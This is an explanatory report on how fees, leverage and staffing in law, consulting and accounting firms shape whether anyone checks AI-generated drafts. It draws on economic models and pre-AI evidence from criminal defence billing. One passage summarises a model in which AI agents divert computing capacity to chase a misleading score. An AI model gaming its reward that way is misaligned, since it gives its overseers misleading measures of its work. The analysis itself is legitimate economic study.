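# How the business models of law, consulting and accounting firms affect the checking of AI drafts

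## How professional firms earn, staff and check their work

Law, consulting and accounting firms sell expert judgement and deliver most of it in documents, such as court briefs, contracts, market studies and audit opinions. Junior staff usually write the first version and senior staff correct it. Generative AI systems can now write that first version in minutes. An *AI draft* is text, analysis or citations that such a system produced, wholly or partly, for professional work. A competent person still needs time to check it. Whether anyone does so depends partly on how the firm charges for and staffs its work, and partly on who outside the firm will read the result.

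Clients can seldom check the work themselves. Economists use the term *credence good* for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. A company that loses a lawsuit rarely knows whether its lawyers wrote a weak brief or had a weak case, so it relies on the law firm's internal checks, which it never sees. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the term *unverified deployment* for putting AI output to use without a competent person checking it first. The paper argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. This argument is theoretical and covers the whole economy, so it leaves open what happens inside a firm with its own rules about pay and promotion.

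### Ranks, fees and hours

Partners own the firm and divide its profits. Under them, law firms employ associates, accounting firms employ managers and staff, and consulting firms employ managers and junior consultants, called analysts at many firms. *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm* (David Maister, 2004) gives the trade's nicknames for these jobs: "finders" bring in clients, "minders" run the projects and "grinders" do the analysis. *Leverage* is the number of non-partner professionals per partner.

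How much leverage a firm can use depends on what it sells. In *Managing the Professional Service Firm*, Maister puts client work on a spectrum. At one end are "Brains" projects, where the problem is so new that even the data gathering needs experienced people. In the middle are "Grey Hair" projects, which resemble ones the firm has done before, so seniors can delegate some of the steps. At the other end are "Procedure" projects, where the steps are well known and juniors do most of them under supervision. Procedure work supports the most leverage, and its predictable steps also make it an obvious candidate for AI drafting.

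Under *hourly billing*, the client pays a set rate for each hour worked. A *fixed fee* is a price agreed in advance that does not change with the hours. A *success fee* depends on the outcome, as when a claimant's lawyer takes a share of the damages. Independence rules bar auditors from charging success fees for audits. Hourly billing dominates American law, and Morris (2026), in *Will the Integration of Artificial Intelligence into the Legal Profession Ethically Require …*, dates this to 1975, when the Supreme Court held that minimum fee schedules broke antitrust law. ComplexDiscovery's *Fault Lines Under Big Law*, citing Thomson Reuters' billing data, reports that roughly 90% of legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements.

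*Utilization*, one of two ratios that connect hours to income, is the share of a person's available time spent on billable work. Maister's model consulting firm aims for 75% from seniors and managers and 90% from juniors. Actual law firms can fall far below that. Clio's *Law Firm Key Performance Indicators*, which pools data from tens of thousands of firms, gives a 2025 average of 38%, or about three hours of an eight-hour day.

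The *realization rate* is the share of the standard value of recorded hours that the firm collects. Firms lose some of that value before the work, through negotiated discounts, and some after it, when a partner writes hours off or a client refuses to pay. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) reports that firms discount associates' time less than partners' time beforehand, charging an average of 91.5% of the standard rate for associates, but write off more of it afterwards. Once the work is done, a firm is therefore least sure of collecting payment for associates' hours, whether they were spent drafting, redrafting or checking.

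### Where a partner's profit comes from

Maister (1994), in *Results and Rewards in the Multi-Group Firm*, breaks profit per partner into four factors:

profit per partner = margin × rate × utilization × leverage

Margin is profit as a share of fees. Rate times utilization (counted as hours billed per person) gives revenue per professional, so the same identity has a shorter form:

profit ÷ partners = (profit ÷ revenue) × (revenue ÷ professionals) × (professionals ÷ partners)

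The last ratio counts the partners among the professionals, which makes it leverage plus one. Maister regards margin (cost control) and utilization (hard work) as "hygiene", and rate and leverage as signs of lasting health. He includes leverage because a group can hand work to cheaper people only after it has built methods and trained those people to use them. The consultancy Edge International reckons in *Will AI change Maister's four profit levers?* that the vast majority of law firms still manage performance by these four numbers.

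A hypothetical law firm has one partner and four associates. Each associate bills 1,800 hours at $500, which brings in $900,000, and costs the firm $400,000. The partner therefore makes $500,000 from each associate, or $2 million in all. The partner also bills 1,200 hours at $1,000 and has $200,000 of overhead, which adds $1 million. If the firm had two fewer associates and nothing else changed, the partner's profit would fall from $3 million to $2 million.

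| Invented firm | Four associates | Two associates |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Costs | $1.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Margin | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Revenue per professional | $960,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Professionals per partner | 5 | 3 |
| Profit per partner | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |

Margin and revenue per professional both improve, and the partner is still $1 million worse off.

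Suppose the two associates left because an AI system now does their drafting, and the firm finishes the same matters as before. Under hourly billing, the firm bills 3,600 fewer hours. To earn the $1 million back on the remaining associates' time, the partner would have to raise their rate from $500 to about $778. Thomson Reuters measured growth of 7.4% in the rates firms agreed with clients in the first half of 2025, so this would equal about six years of increases at that pace. Under fixed fees equal to the old bills, revenue stays at $4.8 million, costs drop to $1 million plus the price of the software, and profit approaches $3.8 million. Clients may not accept that for long, and the profession's rules may not allow it. Morris cites an American Bar Association opinion under which a lawyer who finishes in half the time with AI may not be able to charge the usual flat fee, because the fee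 has to be reasonable. Under either kind of fee, the firm has two fewer people to read drafts.

These figures assume that clients pay for every recorded hour. At 85% realization, each associate brings in $765,000 and leaves $365,000, so a 15% loss of revenue cuts the partner's gain by 27%. The gain from leverage can also be much smaller than in the invented firm. In Maister's example, the consulting firm Guru Associates, a partner would make $260,000 working alone and makes $420,000 with seven staff. The staff therefore add $160,000, or 38% of the partner's profit, although Maister writes that about 60% comes from them.

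### Promotion and the division of knowledge

Leverage also limits how many juniors can become partners. Guru Associates promotes 80% of its juniors after four years and half of its managers after another four, so about 40% of those who join reach the top. The rest leave, under a system called *up-or-out*. Maister calculates that the firm has to double in size every four years to keep even those odds without ending up with too many seniors.

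In *Large Law Firm Misery*, Galanter and Palay (1999) explain why a firm would commit to promoting a roughly fixed share of each entering class, a system they call the promotion-to-partner tournament. A successful lawyer has more reputation, expertise and client goodwill than one person's working hours can use, and so hires associates to work with the surplus. Associates might shirk, or leave and take clients with them. The partner might underrate associates' work to save money, and associates cannot verify the rating. Promoting a fixed share eases the worry about underrating, because the firm has to promote somebody and gains nothing by marking everyone down. Associates compete on the quality of their legal work and on the skills and reputation they build up, so they have a strong personal reason not to send careless drafts to the people who will vote on their promotion.

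Critics dispute that firms promote a fixed share, and the arrangement has loosened in any case. Galanter and Henderson (2008), in *The Elastic Tournament*, describe a small core of owners surrounded by a large "mantle" of employed lawyers, including non-equity partners, permanent associates, and contract lawyers who never competed for partnership. Partners now move between firms and take clients with them. They argue that this gives individual partners less reason to invest in training the next generation, since the benefit goes to a firm they may leave.

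The tournament explains why juniors work hard. It does not explain why firms split work between juniors and seniors at all, and here the usual account is the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies. Expertise is costly to acquire, and an expert who spends the day on easy problems wastes it. So juniors take every problem first, solve what they can and pass up the rest. If a junior can solve a share *z* of problems alone, and each question costs the senior *h* units of time for every unit of the junior's time, one senior can support *n* juniors, where

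n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Leverage can be higher when juniors can solve more problems themselves. With *h* at 0.5, a senior can support five juniors who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who each solve 80%.

Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated what this division of labour was worth to American law offices, using 1992 census data on 9,283 of them. Revenue per lawyer was about $227,000. They estimate that it would have been at most $175,000 if each lawyer had worked alone on a representative share of the office's problems, so hierarchy raised output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on a model and holds the match between clients and offices fixed, and they accept that clients would have offset some of the loss by choosing lawyers differently. Supervision also took time. A first associate allowed a partner in general practice to apply their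 knowledge to 64% more working time, rather than 100% more, because coordination took up the rest. The average partner had only 0.6 associates, so most lawyers did not work in the steep pyramid found in big firms.

### One brief through the review chain

The *review chain* is the sequence of people who check a draft before it leaves the firm. Practice varies a lot, but before generative AI, a brief in a large American lawsuit might have gone through a review chain like the following.

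A partner decides which arguments to make in a brief. A junior associate searches a case database, reads the decisions and writes a first draft. The reading is already a check, since a junior who has opened a case knows that it exists and has some idea of what the court decided. A senior associate then tests the reasoning, checking that each case supports the sentence it follows and that the junior hasn't missed a decision that goes the other way. Next, a paralegal or another junior does the cite-check, which means looking up every reference, comparing names, page numbers and quotations with the original, and running a tool that flags decisions later courts have overruled. The partner reads the nearly finished brief to judge whether the argument will persuade this particular judge and whether it concedes a point the client will need in its next case. The client's in-house lawyer corrects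 facts and sometimes objects to the strategy before the partner signs.

Juniors learn from the corrections to their drafts. Suppose a senior associate strikes out a citation and notes that the court was only summarizing the losing side's argument. The junior learns to ask whose view a passage in a judgment expresses, and will probably look for the same mistake in other people's drafts a few years later. A partner who deletes a sound argument because it would irritate the judge teaches the junior something that is hard to find in any database. Maister compares the arrangement to a medieval workshop, where apprentices worked in exchange for being taught the craft. Clients have paid for much of this training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano notes that a firm can bill a first-year associate at $400 to $600 an hour for reviewing contracts.

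Everyone in this chain relies on the people before them. The partner does not open the cases, because one person has already read them and written the paragraph, and another has looked them up.

### Where an AI draft comes in

Which checks an AI draft misses depends on when AI is used. If the junior has an AI system write the first draft, nobody has read the cases unless the junior then reads them, yet the senior associate receives a draft that looks as if its writer had. If a partner short of time generates a section, it may skip review by both associates, and a paralegal may hesitate to question the partner's work. A passage generated the night before filing can arrive after the cite-check is over. Reviewers can also use an AI system to do their own checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence, because systems with similar blind spots will miss similar errors.

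The best-known error in AI drafts is the *hallucinated citation*, an AI-generated reference to a source that does not exist or does not match the details given. A cite-check catches most of these quickly, because the lookup finds nothing or finds a different case. Morris also lists misstated holdings among AI errors, and these are harder to catch. The case and page number are correct, so only someone who reads the decision will notice that the court held something else. A firm that keeps the cite-check but stops reading the decisions will still catch most hallucinated citations but miss many other errors.

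In Garicano's theory, the hierarchy works because juniors pass the problems they cannot solve up to seniors, who then know where to look. An AI system often answers a hard question in the same assured prose as an easy one, so the senior has to find the difficult passages without that signal. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the skill level above which people can recognize plausible but false output and so can use AI as a tool. People below it compete with AI and cannot supervise it. A new associate, who is the first to receive the AI draft, will often be below the threshold.

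### Who reads the work outside the firm

The other side's lawyers can look up each case cited in a court brief and gain if one turns out to be false, and the judge's clerks may check too. Much legal work has no reader with the same incentive to find errors. The other party's lawyers read a contract with their own client's interests in mind, and a memo of advice may go only to the client.

Most consulting reports are like that memo. Often only the client reads them, and the client hired the firm because it lacked the people or expertise to do the analysis. One of Maister's client types says, "I don't want to know the details, just find the right answer!" A false footnote in a market study can go unnoticed indefinitely, and if the advice turns out badly, there are usually many other possible explanations. Reports that governments commission and publish are an exception, because journalists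 and academics can look up the sources.

In an audit, the company being audited pays the fee, but investors and lenders rely on the opinion, which runs to a few pages, and never see the working papers behind it. A manager and a partner review those papers. For listed companies, a further reviewer from outside the team, usually another partner, goes over the main judgements before the firm signs. In the United States, a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also inspects a selection of completed audits. Audits therefore get much more formal checking than consulting reports. But an inspector may not see an error in an audit file until a year or more later, if that file is selected at all, while the opposing side in a court case may look up a false citation within days of filing.

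## Economic models of when checking an AI draft pays

A firm has little reason to pay for checking an AI draft today if it expects that nobody outside the firm will find an error for a year. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of when a firm or its employee will check drafts anyway. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so the models are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting how often firms check.

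### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The *cost to verify* is the time, pay and delay needed for a competent person to establish that an output is right. They write it as

c_H = w(S) × t ÷ S

S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage for that experience, and t is the delay before an error would show. The firm's verification budget, B, is the most it will pay for a check.

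If AI is cheaper than a person and c_H is below B, the firm can automate the task and check the result. If AI is cheaper but c_H is above B, the task falls into the "runaway risk" zone, where deploying AI without checking its work becomes attractive. People continue to do the remaining tasks because AI cannot yet do them cheaply.

The cost of verifying an AI draft depends heavily on how long its errors take to surface. A cite-check exposes a hallucinated citation in minutes, but a badly drafted exit clause in a ten-year supply contract may do no harm until one side tries to leave. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approved the clause carries the risk until then, so the cost to verify it is high even if reading it takes only an hour. An experienced lawyer can reduce this cost by foreseeing how the clause will work in a dispute.

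But more experienced checkers also cost more. Suppose a partner has twice an associate's experience on the scale used in the formula. If the partner's time costs 1.7 times as much, having the partner check the draft costs 15% less than having the associate do it. If the partner's time costs three times as much, the partner's check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this second case "verification cost disease", and it can make the most difficult work too expensive for the budget.

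The paper's central prediction is a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. It assumes that computing power lowers the cost to automate but leaves computing power out of the cost to verify, so the gap grows almost by construction. The paper acknowledges that software that exposed errors sooner would reduce t and narrow the gap. It also predicts that experience will shrink as AI takes over the routine work that builds it, a process it calls the "missing junior loop".

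The formula has no separate term for the hours a check takes, so it assigns a low cost to a 40-hour review that gives an immediate answer. It also treats the budget B as fixed. Catalini and colleagues note that liability and insurance could raise B, but in a law or consulting firm it depends just as much on who pays for the checker's time.

In an economy-wide model, spending more on checks does not always help. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to chasing a misleading score. If every firm pays for more verification, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. Shifting money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare. The wage effect arises only when all firms spend more on verification, so it gives a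 single firm no reason to check less. The comparison between buying more AI and buying more checking also applies to a single firm, because its technology and review budgets compete for the same money.

### When a worker stops checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and pass on the result unchecked, or give it to the system and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The employer sees whether the task succeeded but does not control how the worker did it.

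In their default example, a worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and bears the full cost of any effort. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 30% of the effort cost. Working by hand succeeds 75% of the time and AI alone 65%. The AI system costs nothing to run. *Verification ability* is how likely a person is to find an error for a given amount of checking effort. With ability *a* and effort *s*, which runs from 0 to 1 and costs the worker *s*, the chance of catching an AI error is

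1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2*as*)

If doing the task by hand costs a worker 2.5, manual work is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 to that worker, and unchecked AI is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker therefore uses AI and only has to decide whether to check it.

Catching an error turns a certain failure into a 75% chance of success. That is worth 14 × 0.75 = 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for redoing the work. Errors occur 35% of the time, so a perfect check would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2*a* per unit, where *a* is ability, so each unit is worth 2.8 × 2*a* = 5.6*a* and costs 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *a* is above about 0.18.

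A worker with ability 0.15 does not check, while one with ability 0.5 puts in effort of about 0.67 and catches about 40% of the AI system's errors.

| | By hand | AI, ability 0.15 | AI, ability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking effort | none needed | 0 | 0.67 |
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 76% |
| Value to worker | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Value to employer | 6.75 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

Both workers are better off with AI, but the employer loses 1.85 on the first and gains about 0.6 on the second. The first worker would catch so few errors that checking isn't worth the effort to them. Neither worker is careless or mistaken about how good the AI system is.

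Some workers check the AI's draft and still leave the employer worse off than with manual work. At an ability of 0.25, the worker puts in effort of 0.37, catches 15% of errors and succeeds 69% of the time, which is worth 5.8 to the employer. With these parameters, ability has to reach about 0.37 before the employer does better with AI than with manual work. Making everyone check at full effort would not fix this. The worker with ability 0.15 would then succeed 71% of the time, for a value of 6.1, and the employer would still have done better with manual work. A professional firm could also spend senior time on the check by giving it to somebody more able, an option the model leaves out.

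### Sudden switches, and better AI that makes things worse

In the basic model, a worker gives the AI system either every task of a given kind or none, because each delegated task adds the same amount to the worker's payoff. Small changes can therefore have large effects. With the default parameters, a weak checker does all the tasks by hand while the cost of manual work is below 1.4. Just above 1.4, the same worker delegates everything and checks nothing, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. A slightly heavier workload could cause this switch.

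A rise in ability can also cause an abrupt change. If manual work has a cost of 0.9, a worker whose ability passes roughly 0.39 switches from working by hand to using AI with a checking effort of about 0.8. The move from unchecked to checked AI is more gradual, because checking effort starts at zero and grows with ability.

Huang and colleagues tested how much these results depend on their model's simplifications. The jumps become smoother when they add a cost for heavy reliance on AI, which leads workers to delegate only some tasks, or when they mix easy and hard tasks. In both versions, some workers still lower the employer's results by using AI. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If workers believe the system succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, more of them delegate when they should not.

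Better AI can also reduce the employer's value. Suppose manual work costs 1.0, ability is 0.15, and the AI system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker, who used to do the task by hand with 75% success, now delegates it without checking, with 70% success. The employer's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2. This can happen only while unchecked AI is less reliable than the worker. At 90% success, even the worker with ability 0.5 in the earlier example would stop checking, and the employer's value would rise to 11.4. So the model doesn't justify requiring a check in general, but it does when the AI system is good enough that people are tempted to skip the check and still less reliable than they are. Fewer tasks fit that description as AI improves.

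One option the paper considers for employers is to pay for checking they can observe, for example through a log of the sources a worker opened. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker with ability 0.15 starts checking, but with an effort of only 0.08, which catches about 2% of errors. A worker with ability 0.5 raises effort from 0.67 to 0.87. Paying for visible checking can therefore lead to only minimal checking by the workers whose drafts need it most.

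Deadlines have the opposite effect. When Huang and colleagues cap the available time or attention at 0.6, anyone who would need more than that to do the work manually has to use AI. Those who are poor at checking then pass on the output unchecked, although some would have preferred to do the work themselves. A junior who gets a research question the evening before a filing is in a similar position.

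None of these results were measured in professional firms. Huang and colleagues chose the default numbers to make the thresholds visible. They also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician was fully correct in 44.7% of cases. With AI, the clinician was fully correct in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI system alone was correct in 36.8%. The pattern fits a worker who gives up some accuracy for speed, but the paper presents it as an illustration of the method, and one clinician would be a weak test.

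### One check under different fees

Huang and colleagues assume that the employer has more at stake than the worker. A professional firm can have much less at stake than its client, and the fee affects whether the firm still pays for a check.

In an invented example, a firm would pay a lawyer $3,000 to spend 10 hours checking an AI draft. The draft has a 4% chance of containing a serious error, and the check would catch 90% of such errors. An error would cost the client $500,000. It would cost the firm $50,000, but only if somebody discovered it, and the chance of that is 30%.

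The check reduces the client's expected loss by 0.04 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $18,000 and the firm's by 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $540. It is clearly worth doing if both sides' losses count. Whether it pays for the firm alone depends on how the firm charges and what the lawyer would otherwise be doing.

| Invented example: fee and staffing | Firm's gain from checking |
|---|---|
| Fixed fee, firm pays extra for the 10 hours | −$2,460 |
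| Hourly billing at $600, 90% realization, firm pays extra for the hours | +$2,940 |
| Fixed fee, salaried lawyer with nothing else to do | +$540 |
| Hourly billing, fully booked lawyer | +$540 |
| Client refuses to pay for checking, fully booked lawyer | −$4,860 |

Under a fixed fee, the firm pays the lawyer $3,000 to check the draft and avoids $540 of expected loss. Under hourly billing, it collects 10 × $600 × 0.9 = $5,400 for the check, which covers the lawyer's pay and leaves a profit. When the lawyer is fully booked, the firm pays the same salary whether or not the lawyer checks the draft, so the cost of checking is the $5,400 those hours would have earned on other work. If the client pays for the check, that payment offsets the lost $5,400 and the firm keeps the $540. If the client refuses to pay, the firm gives up $5,400 to save $540.

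Whether a firm gains from checking therefore depends on more than whether it bills by the hour or charges a fixed fee. A firm with idle salaried staff gains from the check even under a fixed fee, while a busy firm on hourly rates loses heavily if its client won't pay for checking. Hourly billing also rewards the hours a lawyer records for checking, whether or not the lawyer finds any errors, and a client who cannot judge the draft will also struggle to judge the check. Studies from before generative AI have measured whether lawyers work differently under different fees.

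For the fixed-fee firm to check voluntarily, its loss from a discovered error would have to rise from $50,000 to about $278,000 if the chance of discovery stayed at 30%. Alternatively, the check would have to take 1.8 hours instead of 10. Raising the chance of discovery to 100% alone would not be enough, because the check would then save the firm only $1,800 in expected losses, which is less than the check costs.

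The client's expected saving from the check exceeds its $3,000 cost when the chance of a serious error is above about 0.7%. The fixed-fee firm's expected saving exceeds that cost only when the chance is above about 22%, because most of the harm from an error falls on the client. Between these two rates, the check is worth doing for the client but unprofitable for the firm.

The example treats the check as all or nothing, but real firms can do part of it. Suppose the first hour, spent looking up citations, catches 60% of serious errors, and nine more hours of reading the decisions catch another 30%. The first hour costs $300 and saves the fixed-fee firm $360, while the other nine cost $2,700 and save it $180, so the firm looks up the citations and skips the reading. It could then truthfully tell a client that it checks every AI draft, even though the client is left with $6,000 of expected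 loss that the full check would have removed.

### Success fees, reputation and penalties

A success fee gives the firm a share of the client's loss. Suppose the draft is a claimant's brief, the firm takes a third of the damages, and a serious error would reduce them by $500,000. The firm would lose about $167,000 in fees, even if no one traced the result to the error. The check now saves the firm $6,000 in expected fees plus the original $540, so the firm gains $3,540 after paying the lawyer.

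The incentive to check a draft depends heavily on which result earns the fee. An adviser who earns a percentage only if a merger closes has a reason to check for errors that could delay the deal, but less reason to look for a problem that ought to stop it.

The prospect of repeat business can also give the fixed-fee firm a reason to check. If a client who discovered the error would also take away future work worth $400,000 in profit, the check would save the firm another $4,320, turning its $2,460 loss from checking into a $1,860 gain. This incentive depends on clients finding errors. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the future work and the original penalty together would justify spending only $810 on the check. The chance of discovery may well be closer to 5% for a strategy memo than for a court brief.

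*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation cost more than checking does. Its evidence is that courts have punished lawyers for fabricated citations and ordered others to certify their use of AI. This shows that the penalties exist, but whether they are large enough to make checking pay depends on the firm's fee, its other work and its chance of being caught. In the invented example, a $50,000 penalty is much too small.

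### What the client can observe

So far the fee has been fixed in advance. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask which fee a client and a consultant should choose, given how well the client can observe the results and the consultant's actual cost of doing the work.

| | Results hard to observe | Results easy to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs easy to observe** | Hourly billing | Fixed fee for a defined project |
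| **Costs hard to observe** | Retainer (a flat fee for access to advice) | Success fee |

Hybrid fees, which combine a base payment with a variable part, cover the middle of the map. The theory behind it treats hours and results as two imperfect signals of the consultant's effort, and the best contract relies more on the clearer one:

weight on results ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the results signal

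Noise here means variance. If results are four times as noisy as recorded hours, hours should carry four times the weight. If AI then makes hours four times as noisy as before, the two should carry equal weight. As either signal gets noisier, the variable part of the fee should also shrink, because it exposes the consultant to more risk and gives the client little information.

When consultants use AI inside the firm, the client receives the same kind of slides and reports but can no longer tell whether a team spent weeks on them or one person spent an afternoon. Hours therefore become a worse guide to effort. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that firms should move from pure hourly billing towards retainers and hybrid fees. Where a firm installs an AI agent in the client's systems, the agent's logs make results easier to measure, which favours success fees.

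A client can record exactly how much its sales rose after a consulting project and still not know whether the advice, a competitor's mistake or its own sales staff caused the increase. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos call this attribution risk. Better logs cannot remove it, so they expect hybrid fees to remain the best choice for much strategy work. Attribution risk also limits how far success fees can encourage checking, because an error in a market study may have no visible effect on the fee.

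In the paper's model, the consultant chooses only how much effort to put in, and that effort produces value for the client. The model doesn't include a separate decision about whether to check the work, so a contract that rewards effort in general could still lead to a polished report with unchecked sources. The paper's case for fixed fees also assumes that a satisfactory report is good evidence of adequate work. AI weakens that inference, because a draft can read well even if nobody has looked at its sources. The paper allows for AI making hours a worse signal, but not for AI having the same effect on the report.

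The paper leaves out reputation and repeat dealing, which its authors expect to have more effect than the form of the fee on how much a client pays. In the invented example, repeat business determines whether the check happens. The paper's examples come from public information about a handful of companies. Informal talks with three Accenture executives helped inspire it, and Accenture has given general funding to the Stanford lab behind it, but not for this study.

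One of its examples shows how a success fee can discourage human involvement. Salesforce charges for a customer-service agent only when the agent resolves a problem without human help, and charges nothing if the customer asks for a person. A law or consulting firm that charged this way would not be paid for any human checks.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a client who pays an agent a share of the value of its output but cannot see which AI model the agent used or how much computing it bought. The agent uses the cheaper model until its share passes a threshold, then switches to the better one. Sreenivas and Larson calculated a threshold of 37% for two small open models on a set of mathematics problems, where the better model cost four times as much per unit of text. An automated agent that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. A client who raised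 the share from 30% to 32% would therefore still get the cheaper model.

The same logic could apply to a firm choosing between a cheap AI subscription and an expensive one under a fixed fee. But the main model in Sreenivas and Larson assumes that the client can observe output quality at no cost, which is easy to arrange for mathematics problems with known answers, though an appendix adds a constant cost of verification. Professional clients usually fit the model less well even with that addition, since they may be unable to judge quality at any price they would pay.

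### The verification-value paradox

Most of these models explain why people might skip a check. Legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj starts from the premise that lawyers must not skip it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that a proper check uses up most of what AI saves:

net value = efficiency gain − verification cost

*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) hypothesizes that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible because they have to verify everything by hand. The paper argues that this checking is necessary because AI systems have no built-in connection to the facts, users cannot see how the systems reached an answer, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. It adds that checking matters more as lawyers trust AI with more important work.

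Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI system that does legal research that would have taken a lawyer 10 hours, and returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, and the time saved depends almost entirely on that figure. At 10 minutes per citation, the check would take just over four hours and the lawyer would save almost six.

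Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no such timings. It argues that lawyers already check memos from juniors and briefs from partners, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it. It also argues that the paper relies on outdated error rates and ignores newer tools that validate citations. A lawyer replying in the comments points out that a made-up case creates a new kind of work, because someone has to search long enough to be sure it does not exist. Conventional research rarely produces such cases. The lawyer adds that checking the draft's citations will not reveal the cases the AI missed.

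Neither side can settle the dispute without data on how long drafting and checking take. The strong version of the paradox, in which checking time rises to match any time AI saves, seems unlikely to hold across all legal work, because nothing in the argument ties the time needed to check a citation to the time AI saved in finding it. The weaker version, that a firm counting only drafting time will overestimate its savings, is more plausible.

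Yuvaraj's equation also does not specify who receives the value. Any time saved benefits the firm under a fixed fee but reduces its billable hours under hourly billing. If a full check does use up most of the savings, firms that skip it may be overrepresented among those that report large savings from AI. Clients who choose the lowest fixed fee could then be more likely to get unchecked work without knowing it.

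Faster checking would resolve the paradox directly. If reliable software could find each source and put the relevant passage next to the claim, the lawyer would spend less time per citation. Better models would help less directly, because a lawyer who has to check all 25 citations spends about the same time whether two are wrong or none is. Better models save checking time only when the lawyer can safely check fewer citations, which requires knowing the error rate.

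Small error rates add up over a long document. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong, a brief with 25 of them has a 22% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent. At 0.1% per citation, the chance falls to 2.5%, which many firms might accept for an internal memo. But to be 95% confident that the error rate per citation is below 0.1%, a firm would have to check about 3,000 citations and find no errors.

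*From Process to Evidence* (2026) is mainly about the lack of such tests. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to verify less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. A lawyer who cannot run the tests has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience with a tool may not be enough, because its performance can change even when the version name stays the same. Shared testing would spread the cost over many firms, but *From Process to Evidence* finds no outside body of evidence on how often particular tools fail at particular legal tasks.

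## Evidence from before generative AI on fees, staffing and care

In the models above, people take less care when extra care earns them nothing. Economists have tested this assumption on criminal defence lawyers, and accounting researchers have studied a similar question about auditors. Most of the results support the assumption, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and one large change in fees did clients no measurable harm.

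### Flat fees in criminal defence

American states must provide a lawyer for defendants who cannot afford one. Many counties use *assigned counsel*, private lawyers whom a court appoints case by case. The government sets their fees and the courts record how each case ends, so researchers can see what happens to clients when the fee changes.

In *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, Lee (2021) studied a pilot programme in North Carolina. Six counties began paying assigned counsel a flat fee per case in June 2017, while 74 others kept paying by the hour. Officials based the flat fees on average hours, so a typical case paid about the same as before, and the main change was that lawyers no longer earned more for working an extra hour. Lee used 165,526 non-felony cases from 2015 to 2019 to compare the change in the six counties with the change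 in the others.

Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours and closed cases 25% sooner. The share of cases they closed on the day they first met the client rose by 4.3 percentage points, from about 12%. The conviction rate rose by 4.7 points, from about 45%, because more clients pleaded guilty. The incarceration rate rose by 4.6 points, from about 13%.

Lee's explanation allows for lawyers who care about their clients. A lawyer puts a weight θ, between 0 and 1, on the client's result and 1 − θ on income, and stops working when a little more effort costs more than it brings:

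hourly fee: (1 − θ) × extra pay + θ × extra benefit to client = extra cost of effort

flat fee: θ × extra benefit to client = extra cost of effort

A flat fee removes the pay term, so effort falls for every lawyer except one with θ = 1, who ignores money. Lee does not measure θ, but a fall of 11% suggests that most of the effort did not depend on hourly pay.

Only six counties switched to flat fees, and officials chose ones with generally good results for clients. Lee checked whether chance could explain the findings by repeating the analysis as if other, random sets of six counties had switched, and the main results held up. Lawyers in the flat-fee counties could also ask a judge for hourly pay in exceptional cases, and did so in about 10% of cases. Lee left these cases out, but including them gave similar results.

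South Carolina made a similar change with a different outcome. In November 2012 it replaced hourly rates for private defence lawyers with a flat $900 per case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, used records of more than 20,000 cases and estimated that reported hours fell by 48%. Lawyers may have just stopped exaggerating their hours, so Schwall also looked at time in court, which judges can see. Lawyers became about 25% less likely to go to court, and those who did go spent about 30% less time there. Together these figures imply that court time per case fell by nearly half, much like total hours, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

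Clients nevertheless did no worse on any outcome that Schwall measured. Their sentences were about three months shorter, though this difference could be due to chance. Neither guilty outcomes nor the share of cases ending with a lesser charge changed significantly.

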